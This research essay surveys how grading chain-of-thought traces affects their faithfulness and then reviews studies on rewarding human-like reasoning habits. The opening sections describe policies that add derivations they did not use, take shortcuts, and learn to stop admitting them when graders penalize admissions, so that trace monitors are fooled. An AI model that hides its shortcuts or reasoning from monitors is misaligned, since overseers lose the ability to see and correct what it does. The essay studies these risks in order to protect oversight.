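A grader that only reads a trace can't tell whether it is faithful, because a derivation reads the same whether the policy calculated the answer or remembered it. If the reward favors complete derivations, a policy that remembers the answer can score higher by adding a derivation it didn't use, which makes the trace more valid but less faithful. Rubrics that penalize miracle steps could have this effect on some problems and teach real derivation on others, and counting miracle steps wouldn't show which had happened.

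Rewards based on an intervention are harder to satisfy with wording alone. A derivation written to fit a remembered answer should score poorly on Yu and colleagues' test of causal importance, because cutting it short wouldn't change the answer much. But the test shows only that the trace affects the answer, and the trace could still omit other influences, such as a shortcut the model used.

Calibration rewards avoid part of the problem because they compare a written number with a result that the policy can't change by rephrasing. They differ in how much they influence the rest of the text. The combined reward of Damani and colleagues applies to the whole response, including the reasoning. DCPO and CREDO don't apply the calibration reward to the reasoning and answer tokens. This was done to protect accuracy, but it also puts less pressure on the reasoning. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for admitting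 flaws in a proof is similar to a calibration reward, but a model supplies the result that the admission is compared with.

### What to grade

Many models now write out their reasoning and then produce a separate explanation or solution for the reader. Developers can grade only what the reader sees, or grade the reasoning too and accept that it becomes weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

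The main reason not to grade a model's written reasoning is that people need it for oversight. The AI Security Institute argues that developers can't yet guarantee how agents will behave, so they need to monitor agents in use and investigate any incidents. Its pre-release testing indicates that several properties that make this possible are already weakening. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

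A model can be trained to explain its answers clearly without grading its reasoning trace. DeepSeek applied its helpfulness reward only to R1's final summary, and a prover–verifier game could train the solution that the reader sees. The explanation might not match the trace, but if the trace is ungraded, a monitor can compare the two. If the same grader has shaped both, their agreement is much weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

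When nearly every attempt at a task fails, grading the reasoning steps as well as the answer can teach the policy what outcome rewards alone can't. It can also reduce unsound steps that happen to lead to right answers. In coding tasks, light training against a monitor that reads the reasoning trace has made agents more capable and better behaved.

Supporters of grading can also argue that even ungraded traces are unreliable evidence. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read although no reward applied to their content, and on many of Yu and colleagues' tasks, training that rewarded only the answer made the answer depend less on the trace. If traces become less reliable even without grading, it may not be worth giving up better reasoning to protect them.

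That argument is strongest for small models that solve mathematics problems, where a misleading trace does little harm and people can check the solution. It is weaker for agents with access to real systems, because their actions may be hard to interpret without the reasoning behind them. An imperfect trace can still reveal a problem, as most of the traces with shortcuts did at the start of Google's run. It is also hard to detect when traces stop revealing shortcuts, because they then look like traces from a model that has stopped taking them. Google could tell the difference only by examining the solutions too.

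The risk also depends on what the grader rewards or penalizes. Penalizing a trace for admitting a shortcut gives the policy a direct incentive to hide shortcuts, while rewarding a trace for staying in one language gives it little incentive to hide anything. Scoring steps for soundness carries an intermediate risk, since a grader that marks down guesses and doubts may teach the policy to stop expressing them. For agents that people need to monitor, the evidence favors grading the solution and not the written reasoning, at least where grading the reasoning would penalize admissions.

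Keeping the reasoning trace ungraded takes some care, because a grader can receive it by mistake, as happened at Google. Grading the final response could also change the trace indirectly, since the same parameters produce both. Mentions stayed roughly constant in Google's comparison run, which suggests that this indirect effect was small there, but a longer run with a larger model might give a different result.

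## Human-like reasoning: what can be measured and whether to reward it

Reasoning models often write traces that sound like a person thinking, with hesitations, changes of approach and corrections of earlier mistakes, although checking the final answer doesn't directly reward any of these habits. Whether developers should reward them depends partly on which ones training already strengthens and whether those are useful.

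### The habits that training strengthens

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared "thinking" models, which developers train to write long traces, with models that lack this training. They used 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and six benchmarks, three of them with images. GPT-4o labeled 15,282 traces for nine behaviors. To see which behaviors go with right answers, the researchers calculated each one's lift:

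lift = P(correct answer, given the behavior) − P(correct answer, without the behavior)

On the text benchmarks, for example, 71.3% of traces with self-correction had the right answer, compared with 58.9% of traces without it, so the lift for self-correction is 12.4 points. The first two columns of the table show how often each behavior appeared on competition mathematics, and the last shows its lift across all three text benchmarks.

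| Behavior | Thinking models | Other models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the right facts and methods for the field | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 |
| Calibrated confidence | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 |
| Recognizing missing information | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 |
| Tracking goals | 80.4% | 81.7% | +52.5 |
| Citing evidence from the question | 86.1% | 91.2% | +49.1 |
| Planning | 91.2% | 92.3% | +26.3 |
| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 |
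| Testing hypotheses | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 |
| Expressing doubt | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 |

The three behaviors that are much more common in thinking models have the lowest lift. Calibrated confidence has the highest lift on the image benchmarks and nearly the highest on text, but thinking models show it no more often than other models. The ranking was similar for seven leading models on a graduate-level science test.

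Models can also pick up these habits before reinforcement learning. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of the open model OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. The thinking version corrected itself in 34.5% of traces, and the other version in 1.0%.

### What lift can and can't show

Lift is a correlation, and question difficulty can distort it. Harder questions lead to more mistakes to correct and more wrong answers, which makes self-correction look less useful than it is. To control for this, the researchers had a 4-billion-parameter model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, then compared traces with and without each behavior on the same problem.

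| Behavior | Difference in accuracy, thinking version | Difference in accuracy, other version |
|---|---|---|
| Right facts and methods | +60 points | +73 points |
| Calibrated confidence | +31 | +52 |
| Self-correction | +27 | +8 |
| Recognizing missing information | +19 | +16 |
| Testing hypotheses | +5 | +3 |
| Expressing doubt | +1 | −9 |

Calibrated confidence still predicts success well. But in the thinking version, self-correction predicts it almost as well, and better than recognizing missing information does. This weakens the paper's main claim, that training amplifies none of the behaviors that strongly predict success. Self-correction matters most after something has gone wrong. Among traces with at least one detected fault, those that contained a correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often.

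The result for calibrated confidence has another problem, which comparing traces on the same question doesn't solve. GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labeled the traces. By the paper's definition, confidence is calibrated when it matches the strength of the reasoning, so a wrong answer offered with suitable doubt should count. On the text benchmarks, about 970 traces with wrong answers expressed doubt. Yet only about 20 of all the traces with wrong answers (0.6%) received the calibration label, compared with 84.7% of those with right answers. The label seems to mean something close to "confident and right". If so, much of its lift comes from how the traces were labeled.

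Nyandwi and colleagues reply that the label tracks sound reasoning and not only right answers, since it appeared on 95.9% of sound traces but only 3.4% of lucky guesses. But GPT-4o both assigned the label and decided which answers were lucky guesses, so the two judgments may reflect a single overall impression.

A small prompting experiment gives some causal evidence. Asking a 4-billion-parameter thinking model for the three behaviors with the highest lift raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 84.8% to 90.6%, while asking it to express doubt at every step lowered accuracy to 80.2%. The first prompt barely changed how often the model's confidence was calibrated (from 58.6% to 62.0%), but it cut expressions of doubt from 55.0% to 33.8%. The accuracy gain may therefore come more from expressing less doubt than from adding the requested behaviors.

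### Habits that help a model learn

A habit can help a policy during training even if it is a weak sign that an answer is right. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four habits of expert problem solvers: checking results, abandoning failed approaches, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

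Both models began with similarly low scores. After identical reinforcement learning, the Qwen model solved about 60% of the puzzles and the Llama model about 30%. The Qwen model had shown all four habits more often from the start. Fine-tuning the Llama model on examples of the habits before reinforcement learning let it catch up. Examples filled with placeholder text of the same length didn't help, so the extra length alone did not explain the improvement.

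Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as examples that reached right ones. A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already does in some successful attempts. A policy that never abandons a failed approach can't learn when to abandon one. When the examples contained all four habits, the model checked and backtracked more as training went on, but set fewer subgoals and worked backward less.

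These results come from two small models and one puzzle whose answers take only arithmetic to check. They also don't show that more of a habit is always better. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models. Among traces for the same question, longer ones were usually less accurate, and so were those with a larger share of text reviewing earlier work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where more reviewing went with higher accuracy.

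The best predictor was the share of steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. Deleting a failed attempt from traces that had led to wrong answers raised accuracy substantially, which suggests that rejected ideas still influence a model. These results are compatible with the benefit of self-correction on individual questions, because one correction can lead to the right answer even though a long series of failed attempts makes success less likely. Rewarding each correction would also encourage the policy to make mistakes so that it could correct them.

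### How people's reasoning differs

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares models with recordings of people thinking aloud, because comparing models only with each other can't show whether their reasoning habits are human-like. The study uses 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including logical coherence, choosing a strategy, organizing facts by cause and effect, and backtracking. GPT-4.1 scored each element in a trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2), and the researchers adjusted the scores for length. The full collection has 192,212 traces from 18 models. The direct comparison between people and models uses 30 problems, with 1,346 human recordings and 450 traces from 15 models.

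The models' traces contained every element of reasoning that people used, but their logical coherence dropped much less when they failed. People's average coherence score fell from 1.81 on problems they got right to 1.02 on problems they got wrong, while the models' fell only from 1.94 to 1.76. So although a listener can often tell when a person is lost, a model's failed trace may read almost as well as a successful one.

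On problems without a clear goal or a single right answer, people paid slightly more attention to their goals and the limits of their knowledge than they did on ordinary story problems, and checked their work about as much, while models did less of all three. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check themselves through training on verifiable answers, and so do it less when they can't recompute an answer. That is plausible, but the study used only ten problems of each type and didn't compare the same models before and after such training.

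Some of the differences between people and models are less clear than they look. People showed more self-awareness than models overall (0.86 against 0.80), but less when the answer was right (0.82 against 0.87). Their overall lead comes from failed attempts, in which some participants remarked that they weren't good at this type of problem. People also tend to leave familiar steps unsaid when they think aloud, which could explain why most elements appeared more often in the models' traces.

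The researchers then turned the patterns found in successful traces into written instructions. For dilemmas, the instructions were to identify the conflicting positions, think of possible resolutions and work out where each one leads. The five strongest models improved by 9.7 points on problems without clear goals and by 18.8 points on dilemmas. The five weakest gained only 0.8 points on problems without clear goals and lost 3.6 points across all problem types. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions and also supplied the reference answers for problems with no checkable solution, so part of the gain may come from making the models' answers more like Claude's.

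### Similar effort without a reward for it

The length of a reasoning model's trace can predict how long people take to answer, even though an answer check doesn't reward the model for matching human response times. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues, reported this for four kinds of reasoning, both for individual problems within a task and for one task compared with another.

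Later studies have had mixed results. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a similar match on problems that involve finding the best explanation of some facts, even after adjusting for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built from invented words and found no general match, although o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two models from one family and found that changing how much they were allowed to reason didn't change how well they matched people.

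Similar effort is weak evidence of similar reasoning. Multiplying six-digit numbers takes longer than multiplying two-digit numbers by almost any method, so a person and a model could both take longer on the same problems without sharing a strategy. In an account published by MIT's McGovern Institute, one of the researchers says that the models' reasoning traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. The researcher infers that the actual computation probably doesn't happen in language.

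### Rewarding metacognition

Some developers have tried to reward human-like habits directly. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition as Reward*, start from the psychological idea of metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Their policy must list the knowledge a question requires, write a plan, and then solve the problem. If it gets stuck, it can look back for something it missed. The reward is:

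reward = (k + r) / n + a × (1 − 0.3 × s) + correct

GPT-5.1 listed in advance the n pieces of knowledge needed for each question. The policy names k of them at the start and recovers r more by looking back. The number a, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the solution follows the plan, and s is 1 if the policy bypasses its plan to reach the answer and 0 otherwise. The last term is the usual answer check. A larger Qwen model estimates these values during training.

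Training a 9-billion-parameter policy with the metacognitive rewards raised its average accuracy on ten science and medical benchmarks from 64.6% to 67.6%. The same policy reached 65.0% when trained with the standard algorithm, which lacks those rewards. On mathematics and logic, which the training data did not include, the metacognitive rewards raised accuracy by 2.4 points to 75.1%.

The gains are real, but human-like structure may not have caused them. The lists from GPT-5.1 gave the policy information that an answer key lacks, much as a rubric would. The formula also rewards knowledge only for coverage, so adding irrelevant facts doesn't lower the reward, and a vague plan is easier to follow than a precise one. The three parts count equally, so a wrong answer with complete knowledge and a faithfully followed plan earns 2, the same as a right answer that covers half the knowledge and scores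 0.5 for following its plan.

Naming the required facts is also only a small part of metacognition, which includes judging whether one's own knowledge is good enough. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often use the word for simple reflection and revision, and that studies reach conflicting conclusions about whether models have metacognition at all.

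Training a policy to judge reasoning may develop that ability more directly than rewarding text that looks reflective. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on about 70,000 comparisons between pairs of reasoning traces. Here too, the extra information came from a stronger model, which explained which trace in each pair was more trustworthy. After ordinary mathematics training, a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned from the comparisons scored 2.2 points higher on mathematics than one that hadn't, and 5.6 F1 points higher on declining questions it couldn't properly answer.

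### Rewarding social thought

Social situations rarely have an answer that a program can check. *Think Socially via Cognitive Reasoning* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2025) trains a policy to build its reasoning from six kinds of step taken from social psychology: observation, attribution, motivation, regulation, efficacy and behavior. In one example, a coach is choosing the last member of a robotics team, and the policy has to predict how a student named Carlos will act. It observes that the coach smiled at another student, interprets the smile, considers Carlos's easygoing personality and predicts that he will give a friendly nod.

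The reward has four terms:

reward = format × (w₁ × preference + w₂ × diversity + w₃ × length)

Format is 1 if the steps carry the right labels and 0 otherwise. Preference is a reward model's estimate that the response beats three reference responses. The length term favors traces about as long as good examples, to discourage rumination. The diversity term is higher when a trace uses kinds of step that are rare among the other attempts:

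diversity = average of −ln(frequency of each kind of step used)

A kind of step with frequency 0.5 contributes 0.69 to this average, and one with frequency 0.1 contributes 2.30. The diversity term rewards a rare step whether or not it suits the situation, so only the preference term discourages pointless variety. The preference term is a rough guide, since the reward model matched people's judgments only 58.6% of the time.

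Zhou and colleagues report that the method improved the models' social responses and helped people make better social decisions. But little of the training data came directly from people. DeepSeek-R1 condensed Reddit posts into situations, wrote the questions, simulated the chains of thought and ranked the results, so the policy learned one model's simulation of human thought. Experts approved 96.8% of a sample of 500, which shows that the examples were acceptable but not that people think this way.

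### Stories with psychological depth

Another kind of human-likeness is whether readers find the characters in fiction and their feelings convincing. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model wrote them. Each pair contained one story from a reasoning model and one from a model without reasoning training.

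| Comparison | Readers who preferred the reasoning model | Model judge's choices for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

None of the three human results differs clearly from an even split. The DeepSeek comparison is the most informative about reasoning training, because R1 and V3 started from the same base model, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably differ in many other ways. Readers found GPT-5's stories more empathetic than GPT-4o's, so the lack of a clear overall preference doesn't mean the stories were alike. The readers also hardly agreed with one another. One chose the reasoning model in 80% of pairs, and another chose it in 36.7%.

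The model judge chose the reasoning models almost every time, even though the researchers had selected its settings to match human ratings of earlier stories. Its preference partly followed sentence length. Using this judge as a reward would push a policy strongly toward a style that readers as a group barely favored, and the reward would not reflect how much their tastes varied.

### Whether resemblance should be the goal

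The main objection to rewarding human-like reasoning is that people often reason badly. Li and colleagues cite a classic experiment, the selection task. In a common version, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The right choice is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4, and a reward for resembling people would teach a policy to make the same mistake. People do much better when the same logic appears as a familiar social rule, such as a minimum age for drinking.

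Human confidence is also flawed. Liu and colleagues note that weak students often overestimate how well they will do. A policy that copied people faithfully could become overconfident too, and would then be less useful than one trained with a plain calibration reward. Copying human methods may also keep a policy from finding better ones, as DeepSeek feared with R1-Zero.

Supporters of human-like reasoning can answer that they don't want models to copy human mistakes. People have to check what models produce, and an argument is easier to check when they recognize the reasons in it. Shared strategies also help people learn, which matters to the mathematicians who want proofs to bring understanding. Human reasons may improve accuracy too, as they seemed to for judges trained to match annotators' reasons.

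Much of the disagreement about whether to reward human-like reasoning disappears once developers specify their aim. If they want people to follow an argument, they can reward the explanation that readers see and test whether readers catch its errors. If they want to solve problems, human habits seem most useful as a starting point. Gandhi and colleagues trained a model on examples of these habits and then rewarded only correct answers, so training kept the habits that helped and gave no reward for merely looking thoughtful. Rewarding the visible habits is riskier, because a model can easily write text that expresses doubt or announces a correction without the judgment that makes these habits useful in people.

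When people's reasoning fails, it becomes visibly incoherent. This may be the human trait that would help overseers most, though it would be hard to reward. A grader could favor confused-sounding text on questions the policy gets wrong, but the policy might then learn to sound confused on hard questions whether or not its reasoning had failed.
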